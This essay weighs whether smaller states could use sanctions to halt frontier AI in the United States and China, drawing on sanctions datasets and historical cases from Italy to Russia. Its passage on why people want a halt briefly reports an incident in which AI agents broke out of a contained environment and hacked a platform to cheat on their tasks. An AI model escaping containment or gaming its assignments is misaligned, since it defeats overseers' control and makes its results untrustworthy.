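# Could a coalition of smaller states use sanctions to halt frontier AI in the United States and China?

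## What would it mean for smaller states to sanction a great power over AI?

Economic sanctions are limits on trade, finance or travel that a government imposes on another country for a political purpose. Governments have used them against invasions, nuclear weapons programmes and apartheid. Some campaigners now propose that states that do not build the most capable AI systems jointly sanction the two that do, the United States and China, until they stop.

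The United States and China are the great powers here. Every other state counts as smaller, however rich, including "middle powers" such as Japan, Germany, South Korea and the Netherlands, as well as states with no AI industry.

### Frontier AI and the countries that build it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the projects that build them. A general-purpose system can write software, answer medical questions and translate a contract without a separate design for each task. Developers train a system by running specialised chips for weeks or months to adjust it to very large amounts of data. Compute is the processing power needed to train the system and then to run it.

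Because the frontier keeps moving, lawmakers usually define it by a fixed amount of training compute. A 2025 Californian law sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 training operations, or a hundred trillion trillion calculations. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) used that threshold in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* to decide which places host a frontier developer. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train and release general-purpose models, but their estimated compute fell below the threshold.

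Frontier AI development is concentrated in the United States and China, as are the computing hardware and investment behind it. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China had 15%. Germany, Japan and France had marginal shares, despite their long-standing strength in scientific supercomputing. On Epoch AI's figures, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. The Next Web (2026), reporting on Stanford University's yearly AI Index, said private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China.

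The United States and China are much closer in AI performance than in AI spending. According to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), the top American model led by only 2.7% in March 2026. An embargo that stopped only American developers would leave Chinese developers working close to the frontier, so a coalition that wanted to halt frontier AI would have to target both countries.

### Why some people want it stopped

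Calls to slow or stop frontier AI development grew much louder in 2026. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, traces the change partly to an incident that summer, when a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a contained environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on their assigned tasks. Anthropic then reported that users had tried to get its model Claude to help with research that could aid in building biological weapons. An older worry is that if AI systems can design more capable successors, people may lose the ability to correct them. By mid-September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had asked for a slowdown.

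Others want to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to do so without waiting for another accident. The same day, lawmakers in Washington unveiled a bill that would ban it permanently and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. The bill has not become law.

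States outside the race also fear how it might end. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* forecasts that a contest between great powers would end with one of them dominating everybody else, with AI beyond human control, or with a major war that the losing side starts while it still can. The forecast depends on the strong assumption that the best AI will also produce the fastest improvements in AI, so that a lead can only grow. By the paper's own account, the future becomes much harder to predict if progress levels off before that point.

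Opponents of a halt mostly cite the rivalry between the United States and China. In NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), President Trump called the warnings exaggerated and said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium because China would overtake the United States. Martin describes a broader fatalism in the industry, a belief that somebody will eventually build the technology if it is possible and that an indefinite pause is therefore impractical.

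Smaller states have little control over frontier AI through ordinary law. Schwab and colleagues observe that each has to govern models made abroad by companies it can neither license nor tax. In the twenty jurisdictions they mapped, only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law, and none outside the European Union legally required a model developer to carry out evaluations. Building a rival would not solve the problem either. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that middle powers cannot match the United States or China across the whole range of AI technology.

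In late 2025 two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, proposed that middle powers sign an agreement to restrict AI-related trade with states outside it, escalating as far as full economic isolation if those states kept developing frontier AI. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht credits the organisations with being honest about how much pressure a halt would take, but thinks that needing so much pressure makes the plan impossible to sell.

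### Senders, targets and kinds of sanction

The state or coalition that imposes a sanction is the sender, and the state it is imposed on is the target. Iacoviello (2025), in *International Economic Sanctions*, distinguishes sanctions from ordinary trade policy by their purpose. A tariff meant to protect domestic carmakers is trade policy, but a ban on buying another country's cars until its army leaves a neighbour's territory is a sanction, even if it helps domestic carmakers just as much.

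An embargo is a ban on trade. It is often a complete ban, like the American embargo on Cuba, but it can also cover one class of goods, such as oil or arms. An export control requires a licence to send certain goods or knowledge abroad. When a government uses export controls to hold back another country's technology, Iacoviello classes them as technological sanctions, a third type alongside trade and financial sanctions. Smaller states could use all three types against American AI. They might refuse export licences for chipmaking equipment, ban American AI services from their markets or freeze an AI company's assets.

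Smaller states would be reversing the usual direction of sanctions. According to Iacoviello, the United States has initiated nearly half of all recorded sanctions, and the European Union and the United Nations are the other main senders. He also notes that sanctions by small economies acting alone often fail because they cost the target little and the sender a lot.

### Coercion

One way sanctions can stop a policy is through coercion, in which the sender makes the policy so expensive that the target government chooses to drop it. The sanctions on South Africa from the early 1960s to the mid-1990s are an example. The South African government could have kept its race laws under any embargo, so sanctions could affect apartheid only by influencing the government's decisions. Iacoviello credits them with contributing to apartheid's end.

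A target gives in when the cost it expects from holding out against the sanctions (C) exceeds the value it places on the disputed policy (V).

Two complications make the condition harder to meet. The first is that the target may doubt that complying will end the sanctions. A government that expects them to stay in place whatever it does has no reason to comply, so the promise to lift them matters as much as the threat. Let q be the probability, as the target sees it, that the sanctions will end if it complies. Holding out is worth V − C to the target, while complying is worth −(1 − q)C because the sanctions may continue anyway. Complying is therefore the better choice only when qC > V.

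The other complication is substitution. A target that loses one customer or supplier looks for another, and Iacoviello uses the established name "black knights" for countries that step in, for profit or for strategic advantage. Trade of this sort, whether by firms or by third countries, is sanctions busting. Write L for the loss the target would suffer if it could replace nothing, and s for the share of that loss it manages to avoid. The cost that counts is then (1 − s)L, and the whole condition becomes:

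q × (1 − s) × L > V

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that sanctions would cost a target $100 billion if it could replace none of the lost trade. If it finds other partners for 40% of that trade, the cost falls to $60 billion. If it also sees a 50% chance that the senders would keep their word, the pressure is worth $30 billion, and the government would keep any policy it values more than that.

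V is what the government in power thinks the policy is worth, and for frontier AI a large part of that is fear. A president who believes that the winner of the AI race wins everything will put V very high. Johnson's objection suggests one way V could fall. His stated reason for refusing a moratorium is that China would carry on, and a coalition that was visibly stopping China as well would weaken that reason. The same applies in Beijing if the coalition is visibly stopping the United States. Pressure on only one great power has the opposite effect, because the other then has more to gain from continuing.

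Sanctions also impose costs on the sender, which forgoes trade, pays for enforcement and may face countersanctions, the sanctions that a target imposes in return. Iacoviello cites a game-theoretic result by the economists Jonathan Eaton and Maxim Engers that sanctions succeed only if the sender can bear its costs for longer than the target can bear the pressure. A coalition would therefore have to stay together and keep meeting the condition above until the target gives in.

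### Denial

Denial means withholding something the target needs to carry out a policy, so that the policy stalls whether or not the government wants to continue. Since 2019, for example, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands have imposed increasingly strict controls on the sale to China of cutting-edge chips and the machines that make them, according to the Munich Security Conference. Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, stated the aim in December 2023: "No way are we going to let them catch up" (quoted in CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*).

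That sentence contains no demand, so China could not satisfy it by changing a policy. Iacoviello sees little expectation that the senders will lift the controls in the foreseeable future, whatever Beijing does. This would be a serious defect in a coercive sanction, because it sets q close to zero, but denial works without any promise of relief.

It does need a good that the target cannot replace. If the target can buy the good from someone else, make it at home, use a stockpile or redesign its product to do without, the sanction only raises the target's costs. Chinese firms have invested heavily in making their own chips since the controls began, and Chinese models were close behind the best American ones in early 2026. The senders tightened the controls in stages, which gave China a motive and time to adapt.

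A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that few suppliers can perform and that nobody can soon replace. TRENDS's *The Compute Hierarchy* summarises an argument by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman that globalisation routed most cross-border activity through a few hubs, and that whoever controls a hub can cut others off from it. In AI, people can easily copy data, algorithms and finished models, but hardware has to be manufactured, and a few firms, some of them in smaller states, perform the hardest steps.

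The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which works on agreements to halt superintelligence, argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could hold back countries that refused to join. But the coalition it proposes is led by the United States and China. A coalition of smaller states would lack the American companies that own most of the world's AI compute. Leicht grants that states in the chip supply chain have real leverage but says using it would be economically suicidal.

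A single embargo can serve both denial and coercion. For example, smaller states could cut off chipmaking equipment and offer to restore it in exchange for a halt. But the two aims conflict. A state that seeks denial wants the embargo to last, and a target that suspects this will work on replacing the equipment because it doesn't expect compliance to end the embargo.

### A halt, a delay or a lesser concession

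A halt means that developers stop building more capable systems, permanently or until some condition is met. Systems already in use could stay in use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt that would last until AI development can continue without catastrophic risk. To get a halt by coercion, smaller states would have to make a government order its companies to stop and keep that order in force. Denial would have to cut off supplies so thoroughly that developers could make no progress even with the chips they already owned.

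A delay means that the same systems arrive later, which some people want. A plan previewed in Axios' *First look* (2026) calls for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, with development spread over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Martin says the hope behind such "pacing" is to slow development enough for people to get the guardrails right. An embargo would be a worse way to gain time, because a chip shortage doesn't oblige developers to spend the extra months on safety, and a shortage that hurt one great power more than the other would change who was ahead.

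Smaller states might also settle for a concession short of a halt, which is what their leaders have actually requested. In September 2026, leaders and ministers from twenty countries, along with the president of the European Commission, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. They asked for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation, shared reporting of serious incidents and a possible international institution to set standards and enable verification, but they threatened no sanctions. A great power would give up far less by agreeing to this than by stopping, so V is lower and weaker sanctions might be enough. Denial alone could not achieve it, because testing and reporting need the target's cooperation. The signatories included Germany and the Netherlands but not Japan or South Korea.

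## How often have economic sanctions worked?

Published success rates for economic sanctions range from under 5% to 56%. The studies cover much the same history but differ mainly in which episodes they include and how far a target must give way for the sanctions to count as a success.

Until the 1980s most scholars studied one episode at a time and concluded that sanctions don't work. Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*, point out that these scholars chose episodes that were prominent because they had gone on for years without success.

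### The main datasets

Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott built the first large dataset of sanctions cases. Their 1990 edition listed 115 cases since 1914, of which 40 were successes. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) extended the list to 174 cases, from the Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War to a threat of sanctions against Ecuador after a coup in 2000, with a success rate of 34%.

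*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* gives each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sender got the result it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. It multiplies the scores and counts a product of 9 or more as a success. Since 2 × 4 is only 8, a case needs at least a 3 on both scales. This means the sender got at least part of what it wanted and the sanctions helped substantially, though other factors may have helped too.

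In 1997 the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes in the 1990 edition and accepted only five. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Sanctions Dud* summarises his argument.

Morgan and his colleagues built a separate dataset, called TIES, that includes threatened sanctions as well as those that took effect. A case can begin with an official's statement or a draft law, as long as it identifies the behaviour the sender objects to. In 40% of the 1,412 cases, the sender never went beyond a threat. Disputes about trade itself, such as one country's tariffs on another's goods, make up 48% of the cases.

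The largest collection is the Global Sanctions Data Base, whose latest release has 1,794 cases from 1950 to 2025, not counting threats. It is so large partly because it divides some episodes into several cases. Its compilers explained on VoxEU that they reread every case in the Hufbauer list and found additional cases inside some of them. They also checked their list against TIES and against EUSANCT, a dataset of European, UN and American sanctions since the Cold War. Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Sanctions Data Base*, warn that a rise in the number of cases doesn't mean a proportional rise in economic impact.

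The best-known overall result from this database comes from an earlier version with about 1,100 cases. Koeze (2022), in *Boycotts, Not Bombs*, reported that senders at least partly achieved about half of their stated goals and completely achieved about 35%. These are shares of goals, and one case can have several goals.

| Count | Period | Cases | What counts as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
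| Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott, 1990 edition | 1914–1990 | 115 | Sender at least partly got its way and sanctions helped substantially | 35% |
| Pape's recount | 1914–1990 | 115 | Target conceded, and neither force nor a trade dispute explains the case | 4% |
| Hufbauer and colleagues, 2007 edition | 1914–2000 | 174 | Same as in 1990 | 34% |
| Morgan and colleagues, strict count | 1945–2005 | 1,412 | Target gave way fully or partly | 27%, or 37.5% of cases with a known outcome |
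| Morgan and colleagues, settlements included | 1945–2005 | 1,412 | Target gave way or the two sides settled | 41%, or 56% of cases with a known outcome |
| Global Sanctions Data Base, as reported by Koeze | 1950–2019 | About 1,100 | Sender at least partly achieved a stated goal | About half of goals |

### Settlements and unfinished cases

The success rate in the TIES data depends heavily on how success is defined. Targets gave way, fully or partly, in 384 cases. Counting negotiated settlements as successes raises the total to 576, but a settlement is a weaker result for the sender, which usually has to concede something as well.

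Excluding the 388 cases without a known outcome raises the rate again. Some of these disputes were still going on, and the researchers could not establish how the others had ended. Counting them all as failures assumes that none of the unfinished sanctions will ever work, but it is probably too generous to exclude them and so treat them as likely to turn out like the finished ones. Stubborn targets take longer, so they are more likely to be among the unfinished cases.

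Morgan and colleagues also tried a third measure. Their coders scored how fully each side had achieved its aims, and a case counted as a success if the sender's score was higher. By this measure, sanctions succeeded in 32% of all cases, or 44% of those with a known outcome. The coders often disagreed about the scores. One might give the sender 8 and the target 6 where another gave 4 and 3, but they nearly always agreed on which side had the higher score.

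The Global Sanctions Data Base has the same problem with unfinished cases. *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) counts 455 cases whose stated aim was to defend human rights. About 40% ended in total or partial success, 15% in failure and 5% in settlement, while another 40% were still in place. The success rate is therefore about 40% of all the cases but about two-thirds of those that had ended.

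Felbermayr and colleagues judge outcomes from public documents and the official announcements of the sanctioning governments. A government that has tired of a sanction has a motive to announce that it worked, so this method probably overstates success rates. They advise caution about declarations that end sanctions after many years, since the government's aims may have changed.

### Pape's objection and the replies to it

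Pape's main complaint was that Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott credited sanctions with results that military force produced. He argued that the direct or indirect use of force settled 18 of their 40 successes. Removing those cases cuts the success rate from 35% to 19%. In another eight, he argued, the target never made the concession that the sender demanded, and removing those as well lowers the rate to 12%. He classed six more as ordinary trade disputes and found three too unclear to judge.

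He called the issues trivial in three of the five successes he accepted. In 1979, for example, Canada gave up a plan to move its embassy in Israel from Tel Aviv to Jerusalem. In the two more substantial cases, South Korea dropped the purchase of a French plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel under American and Canadian pressure, and Nepal agreed to consult India on defence after India sanctioned it for buying Chinese anti-aircraft guns.

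Pape blamed nationalism for the poor record. People often accept hardship rather than abandon what they see as the national interest, and foreign pressure can make even an unpopular ruler look like its defender. His example was Iraq, where sanctions had shrunk the economy by nearly half in five years without making Saddam Hussein give in. In terms of the earlier condition, sanctions may raise V, the value the government places on the policy, while also raising the cost of keeping it. Koeze cites the political scientist Dursun Peksen, who similarly found that isolation can lead elites to unite behind an authoritarian leader.

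A count of successes and failures doesn't show this kind of damage. *When Do Imposed Economic Sanctions Work?* (2019), a review of the research, criticises scholars for grouping sanctions that made matters worse with those that changed nothing. The difference could be large for an AI embargo, since a failed one might leave the target with a bigger domestic chip industry and more determined to win the AI race.

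Elliott replied in 1998 that Pape had changed the question. She and her co-authors had asked whether sanctions contributed to a result, often alongside diplomacy or force, while he asked whether sanctions could produce it alone. But in the 2007 edition, Hufbauer and colleagues, including Elliott, conceded much of Pape's point about large demands. They wrote that in such cases sanctions are "seldom sufficient to achieve even a modest part of the objectives" without force or the threat of it. For small demands, they found that military force made little difference to the outcome, which is hard to reconcile with Pape's view that sanctions hardly ever work by themselves.

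David Baldwin, another political scientist, objected to how people used success rates. A government deciding whether to impose sanctions needs to compare their benefits and drawbacks with those of its other options, including war and doing nothing. Even a policy with a 5% chance of success can be the best one available.

Baldwin's point holds for any sender, but it doesn't make sanctions more likely to work. Pape's standard for judging success fits a coalition of smaller states better than Elliott's, because such a coalition could not credibly threaten to attack the United States or China and would have to succeed with sanctions alone. Episodes that ended with bombing or an invasion are poor evidence that it could.

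### Threats and selection effects

A government that expects to give in under sanctions can avoid them by giving in to the threat. The governments that are sanctioned have already decided to hold out. A dataset of only imposed sanctions therefore consists largely of the harder cases, a distortion researchers call a selection effect.

As an invented example, suppose senders threaten 100 targets with sanctions, and 30 of the targets would rather comply than endure them. Twenty of those 30 give in to the threat. The senders then impose sanctions on the other 80 targets, and the remaining ten of the 30 comply. A dataset of only imposed sanctions would show ten successes in 80 cases, or 12.5%, even though economic pressure worked in 30 of the 100 disputes.

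Selection can also hide why sanctions succeed. *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of sanctions backed by an international institution. If institutional backing makes sanctions more costly, many targets will yield as soon as an institution threatens them, and only the most determined will hold out until the sanctions begin. Someone who looked only at imposed sanctions might wrongly conclude that the backing made little difference.

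In TIES, 262 of the 576 successes (45%) came before the sender had imposed any sanctions. Excluding cases that never went beyond a threat lowers the success rate only from 41% to 37% (314 of 845 cases), because many threats also failed or the sender dropped them. The rate depends much more on whether settlements count as successes.

No dataset can capture every threat, because a warning given in private may leave no record. A government may also avoid a policy because it expects sanctions, but not all restraint can be counted as a success. The United States has standing laws that penalise any country that sponsors terrorism or tests a nuclear weapon, for example, and most countries were never going to do either. Morgan and colleagues therefore include only explicit threats against an identifiable target.

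Threats of sanctions may also have become less effective. Felbermayr and colleagues found that since the 1990s, the larger a country is relative to another, the more likely it has been to impose sanctions on it, a pattern that did not hold before the 1970s. They suggest that large countries used to get their way by threatening small ones, but as world trade opened up, small countries found more ways around sanctions, so more of them defied the threats and were sanctioned.

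If economic pressure could persuade the United States or China to halt frontier AI, the threat of an embargo might well be enough. The threat would have to be believable, which is difficult for states that would suffer badly from carrying it out. Once an embargo was in force, the coalition would be dealing with a government that had already decided not to give in to the threat.

### Libya under each rule

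Libya's surrender of two bombing suspects shows how the rules can support different verdicts on a single episode. In 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over the Scottish town of Lockerbie. The UN Security Council called on Libya in January 1992 to cooperate with the investigation, and it imposed sanctions that spring when Libya would not. The United States and Britain wanted the suspects tried in one of their own courts, but in 1999 Muammar Gaddafi handed the two men over for trial before Scottish judges in the Netherlands.

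Libya looks like a success by the standard of Hufbauer and colleagues, because it did most of what the senders asked. They cite the handover as an example of how a promise to lift sanctions can persuade a target. A TIES coder would have to decide whether the compromise over the court made this a partial surrender or a negotiated settlement. The strict count includes partial surrenders but not settlements, so that decision would determine whether Libya counted as a success.

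Whether a case counts as a success also depends on when it is measured. The threat of sanctions against Libya failed in 1992, because Libya let them begin, so a study of threats alone would record a failure. A dataset that ended in 1998 would list the case as still in progress, because the result came a year later.

The role of force is the hardest point to settle. American aircraft had bombed Libya in 1986, during a long series of American sanctions that Hufbauer and colleagues treat as a separate case from the UN sanctions. They count the American case as at least a partial success and acknowledge that it involved air strikes. Pape's rule would exclude it. The UN case might still count, since nobody bombed Libya to enforce the UN sanctions, but not if the coder thought Gaddafi gave way because he remembered 1986 and feared another attack.

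### Success by type of goal

Sanctions have worked much more often when the demand was small. Hufbauer and colleagues found that they succeeded in 51% of cases with modest goals, such as freeing a political prisoner, and in 30% of all others. Sanctions meant to change a government worked slightly less than a third of the time, and those meant to stop minor military adventures worked least often.

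The remaining 62 cases are classed as "high policy". Some of these sanctions aimed to weaken a country's military power, including by stopping nuclear weapons programmes. Others sought a different major change, usually the surrender of territory. Senders succeeded in 19 cases. The group includes the world wars, and the Second World War alone accounts for four successes in the whole dataset, because it has two targets and two goals for each. High-policy sanctions without a war therefore succeeded less often than 19 times in 62.

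A demand to halt frontier AI would almost certainly be a high-policy case, since the United States and China both treat the technology as a matter of national strength. Demands for mandatory testing and incident reporting look more modest. But Hufbauer and colleagues may class a demand as major when the target takes it more seriously than the sender does, so a coalition couldn't ensure that its demand counted as modest just by calling it that.

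Successful sanctions also cost their targets much more than failed ones. In cases that sought a major policy change outside the military sphere, the average cost was 5.5% of the target's national income for successes and 0.7% for failures. These averages exclude the UN sanctions on Iraq, whose extreme cost would have distorted them. In a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of the American one, 5.5% would be about $1.65 trillion. Despite the difference in average cost, Hufbauer and colleagues find at most a weak link between economic deprivation and a target's willingness to change course.

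Sanctions succeeded 46% of the time when sender and target had been on cordial terms and 19% of the time when they had been antagonists. When the goal was a major non-military policy change, the rates were 56% and zero, although both groups of cases are small. Japan and the Netherlands are close to the United States, so they would have more goodwill to withdraw from it than from China. A coalition that wanted to stop both countries would still need to succeed against China, the harder target.

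Almost all of this evidence comes from large countries putting pressure on small ones. In the typical case on the Hufbauer list, the sender's economy was about 105 times the size of the target's. Sanctions succeeded about as often when the sender's economy was no more than ten times the size of the target's, which suggests that a very large size advantage is not essential. But this is weak evidence about senders that are smaller than their target, and Hufbauer and colleagues caution against expecting the same results from sanctions on very large, strong and hostile states.

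Smaller states do sanction the great powers, at least nominally. The United States was the most frequent target in TIES, with 103 cases, and China accounted for 3.2% of the total. But nearly half of the cases in TIES are trade disputes, so these numbers are weak evidence that smaller states can force a great power to change its security policy.

### The factors that hold up

Researchers have proposed many explanations for why some sanctions succeed. These explanations often contradict one another, partly because a statistical result can depend on which other factors the researcher includes. For example, the number of allies might appear to matter until the analysis also accounts for how much trade the target lost.

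Bapat and colleagues tested this by running a regression, which estimates the separate effect of each factor, on every possible combination of 18 factors from earlier research. There were 262,143 combinations, and each factor appeared in 131,072 of them. They checked whether a factor's effect kept the same direction throughout and whether it was unlikely, by a conventional statistical test, to have arisen by chance. They used an earlier version of TIES, with cases from 1971 to 2000, and counted a settlement as a success.

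Sanctions were more likely to succeed when they imposed major or severe costs on the target, and when an international institution backed them. Only these two factors were consistently linked to success, whether the analysis covered threats, imposed sanctions or both together. The target's dependence on trade with the sender also seemed to help once sanctions were in force, but its effect was not statistically clear in about half of the models that included both threats and imposed sanctions.

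The evidence for other supposed advantages was weaker. Having more than one sender made no consistent difference once the models controlled for other factors. Higher costs to the sender raised the chance of success in some models and lowered it in others. Restrictions on exports to the target, which would include an AI chip embargo, tended to go with failure when threats and imposed sanctions were analysed together, though not reliably. In the same analysis, democratic targets gave way less often than autocracies, but on the Hufbauer list they gave way more often. It is therefore unclear whether being a democracy would make the United States easier than China to pressure into giving way.

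These are correlations, and governments don't choose their targets at random. An institution may be more willing to support sanctions against a country that is already isolated and close to giving in, which would make its support look more useful than it was. Felbermayr and colleagues criticize much of the research on sanctions for ignoring such problems. The finding about costs is easier to trust because it fits both the Hufbauer figures and the basic logic of coercion.

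Institutional backing for sanctions would be particularly hard to get against the great powers. The UN Security Council can make sanctions binding on every member state, but the United States and China are both permanent members and can veto any resolution against themselves. Yalcin and colleagues note that Russia used its veto to stop the UN from extending its sanctions on Mali, though Russia's own territory was not at stake. A coalition could turn to the European Union or create its own body, but neither could oblige countries outside it to join the embargo.

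## When have sanctions and embargoes moved large targets?

Governments seldom sanction a country with a larger economy than their own. In the cases that Hufbauer and colleagues collected, the sender's economy was larger than the target's in all but 16, and more than ten times larger in 80%. The median ratio of the sender's economy to the target's rose from 45 before 1985 to 453 in the last fifteen years of the twentieth century. The researchers think this partly reflects a declining willingness to sanction important countries.

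The TIES data are less lopsided. Mertens, in *Sanctions, Countersanctions, and Power*, reports that in 21% of those cases the senders' combined material capabilities were smaller than the target's. Trade disputes, which the Hufbauer list leaves out, probably explain much of the difference.

When states imposed sanctions successfully without being much larger than their targets, they often controlled a strategic commodity or a source of finance. In 1956 Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt after it nationalised the Suez Canal. The United States threatened to block Britain's access to dollar credits while the pound was under pressure, and Britain halted its advance and withdrew. In the 1990s China got France to end arms sales to Taiwan, although China's economy was a third the size of France's. France still delivered the fighter jets it had already sold.

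The target's dependence on trade with the sender matters more when the demand is large. When sanctions sought a major non-military policy change, the sender accounted for an average of 34% of the target's trade in successes and 24% in failures. When they sought to weaken the target's military power, the averages were 37% and 21%. Across all cases the averages were much closer, at almost a third in successes and 29% in failures.

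The European Union, Japan and South Korea together account for roughly a quarter of American goods trade and slightly less of China's, shares close to the average for the failed cases. Adding Canada and Mexico would about double the American share, but both depend on the American market far more than the United States depends on theirs.

Total trade is only a rough guide, however, because a country can sell another very little by value and still supply something the buyer's factories cannot run without.

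### Nine disputes compared

The table covers the best-known attempts to change a large country's policy through economic pressure, along with two small trade disputes that the United States lost. These cases are not a representative sample.

| Dispute | What the senders cut or threatened | Target's exposure | Main demand | What the target did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 1935–36 | Imports from Italy, loans, arms and some raw materials, but not oil | Most of its trade was with the senders | Stop invading Ethiopia | Conquered Ethiopia |
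| Japan, 1940–41 | Aviation fuel and scrap metal, then all oil | About 80% of its oil came from the United States | Leave China and Indochina | Went to war with the senders |
| United States, 1973–74 | Arab oil | Low direct dependence, but exposed to the world price | Make Israel give up land it took in 1967 | Brokered a small Israeli pullback and kept arming Israel |
| Soviet Union, 1980–81 | 17 million tonnes of American grain | Equal to less than a tenth of a year's harvest | Leave Afghanistan | Stayed until 1989 |
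| United States, 2002–03 | European tariffs on $2.2 billion of goods | About 0.3% of its goods exports | Drop its steel tariffs | Dropped them |
| United States, 2015 | Canadian and Mexican tariffs on about $1 billion of goods a year | Less than 0.1% of its goods exports | Drop its meat labelling rule | Repealed the rule for beef and pork |
| Russia, since 2022 | Reserves, banking, technology and most European energy purchases | The European Union bought about half of its crude oil exports | Stop the war in Ukraine | Was still fighting in early 2026 |
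| United States, 2025 | Chinese rare earths | China refines over 90% of the world's supply | Ease tariffs and new export controls | Suspended or withdrew some of them |
| United States, January 2026 | European tariffs on €95 billion of goods | More than a quarter of what it sells to the European Union | Drop the tariff threat and the claim to Greenland | Dropped the threat, then accepted Danish sovereignty |

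### Sanctions against invasions

Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935, and about six weeks later the League of Nations imposed sanctions. Around fifty member states stopped buying Italian goods but kept selling Italy oil, coal and steel, and Britain left the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships. Britain and France feared a war with Italy and wanted Mussolini's help against Hitler. They also doubted that an oil ban would hold, because the United States, the largest oil producer, was not a League member. Italian troops took the Ethiopian capital in May 1936, and the League ended the sanctions in July.

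Hitler's interpreter, Paul Schmidt, recalled Mussolini saying that an oil embargo would have forced him out of Ethiopia within a week. If Mussolini was right, Italy fits what Jentleson (2000), in *Economic Sanctions and Post-Cold War Conflicts*, calls a false negative, meaning sanctions that failed but could have worked if the senders had used them differently. But he may have been wrong, since American companies might have supplied the oil.

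The League's leading members left out oil because they wanted the target's help against another threat. Japan, South Korea and much of Europe rely on American forces for their defence, so in an AI coalition they too would have a reason to exempt whatever would hurt Washington most.

The senders did cut off Japan's vital input, oil. The United States restricted sales of aviation fuel and scrap metal in 1940, three years into Japan's war in China. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, Washington froze Japan's assets, and officials then refused to release money for oil. Britain and the Dutch East Indies joined in. Japan had perhaps two years of oil in storage, and less if it fought a major war.

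This gave the Japanese government a deadline, because its navy would slowly run out of fuel if it waited. Giving in would mean losing what it had fought for in China. In December 1941 it attacked the United States and Britain and set out to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. Drezner, in *How not to sanction*, concludes that sanctions in this period helped start and widen the Second World War. Sanctions were not the only cause, since Japan already had plans to expand southwards and Germany's victories in Europe had left the British, French and Dutch colonies in Asia poorly defended.

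The oil embargo was highly effective at denying Japan oil, since no other supplier could replace the United States. But a target that can't replace an input may try to take it by force while its stocks last. A coalition planning a chip embargo would have to consider the same danger, particularly for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips and which China claims as its territory.

The American grain embargo on the Soviet Union failed because other countries sold the Soviets grain. President Jimmy Carter announced the embargo in January 1980, days after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. He blocked 17 million tonnes of sales and let through 8 million tonnes that an existing agreement guaranteed. Argentina refused to cooperate and greatly increased its exports to the Soviet Union, which also bought more from other producers. The Soviets paid more and rearranged their shipping,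 but they replaced most of the blocked grain.

American farmers were furious. Ronald Reagan promised during the 1980 campaign to end the embargo, and he did so in April 1981, while Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan. Hufbauer and colleagues compare such measures to an unfair tax on a single sector, because the industry that loses the sales pays for a policy meant to benefit the whole country. In 1985, Congress limited embargoes that covered only farm goods to 60 days unless it voted to extend them. If the largest economy in the world could not sustain an embargo for sixteen months, smaller states would need a plan to compensate the companies that lost business.

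The coalition against Russia since 2022 is the best modern test of broad sanctions on a large country. The combined economy of the United States, the European Union, Japan and their partners is more than twenty times the size of Russia's. They froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves, cut major Russian banks off from the main international payment messaging system and restricted exports of chips and machinery to Russia. The European Union later banned most imports of Russian oil.

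Russia redirected much of its oil to India and China, usually at a discount, and imported Western chips through third countries. Its economy shrank by only about 1% in 2022 and grew by more than 3% in each of the next two years, largely because of military spending, before slowing sharply in 2025. The war was still continuing in January 2026, nearly four years after the full-scale invasion, and Bruegel's *The end of the Turnberry truce* (2026) judged that the European Union had become much better able to help Ukraine defend itself.

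The sanctions have made the war more expensive for Russia and may have weakened its army. By that point they had not worked as coercion, possibly because the senders pursued several aims at once. They wanted to punish Russia, reduce its income and end the war, and they could achieve the first two without offering any sanctions relief. Drezner considers unclear or inconsistent demands an underrated cause of failure, though his evidence comes from Iraq and Iran. Clearer terms probably would not have changed the Russian government's mind about a war it describes as a matter of national survival.

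### The Arab oil embargo

In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its neighbours, Arab oil producers cut their output and stopped selling oil to the United States and the Netherlands, which they accused of helping Israel. They wanted Israel to leave the territory it had occupied in 1967. The price of oil roughly quadrupled within three months.

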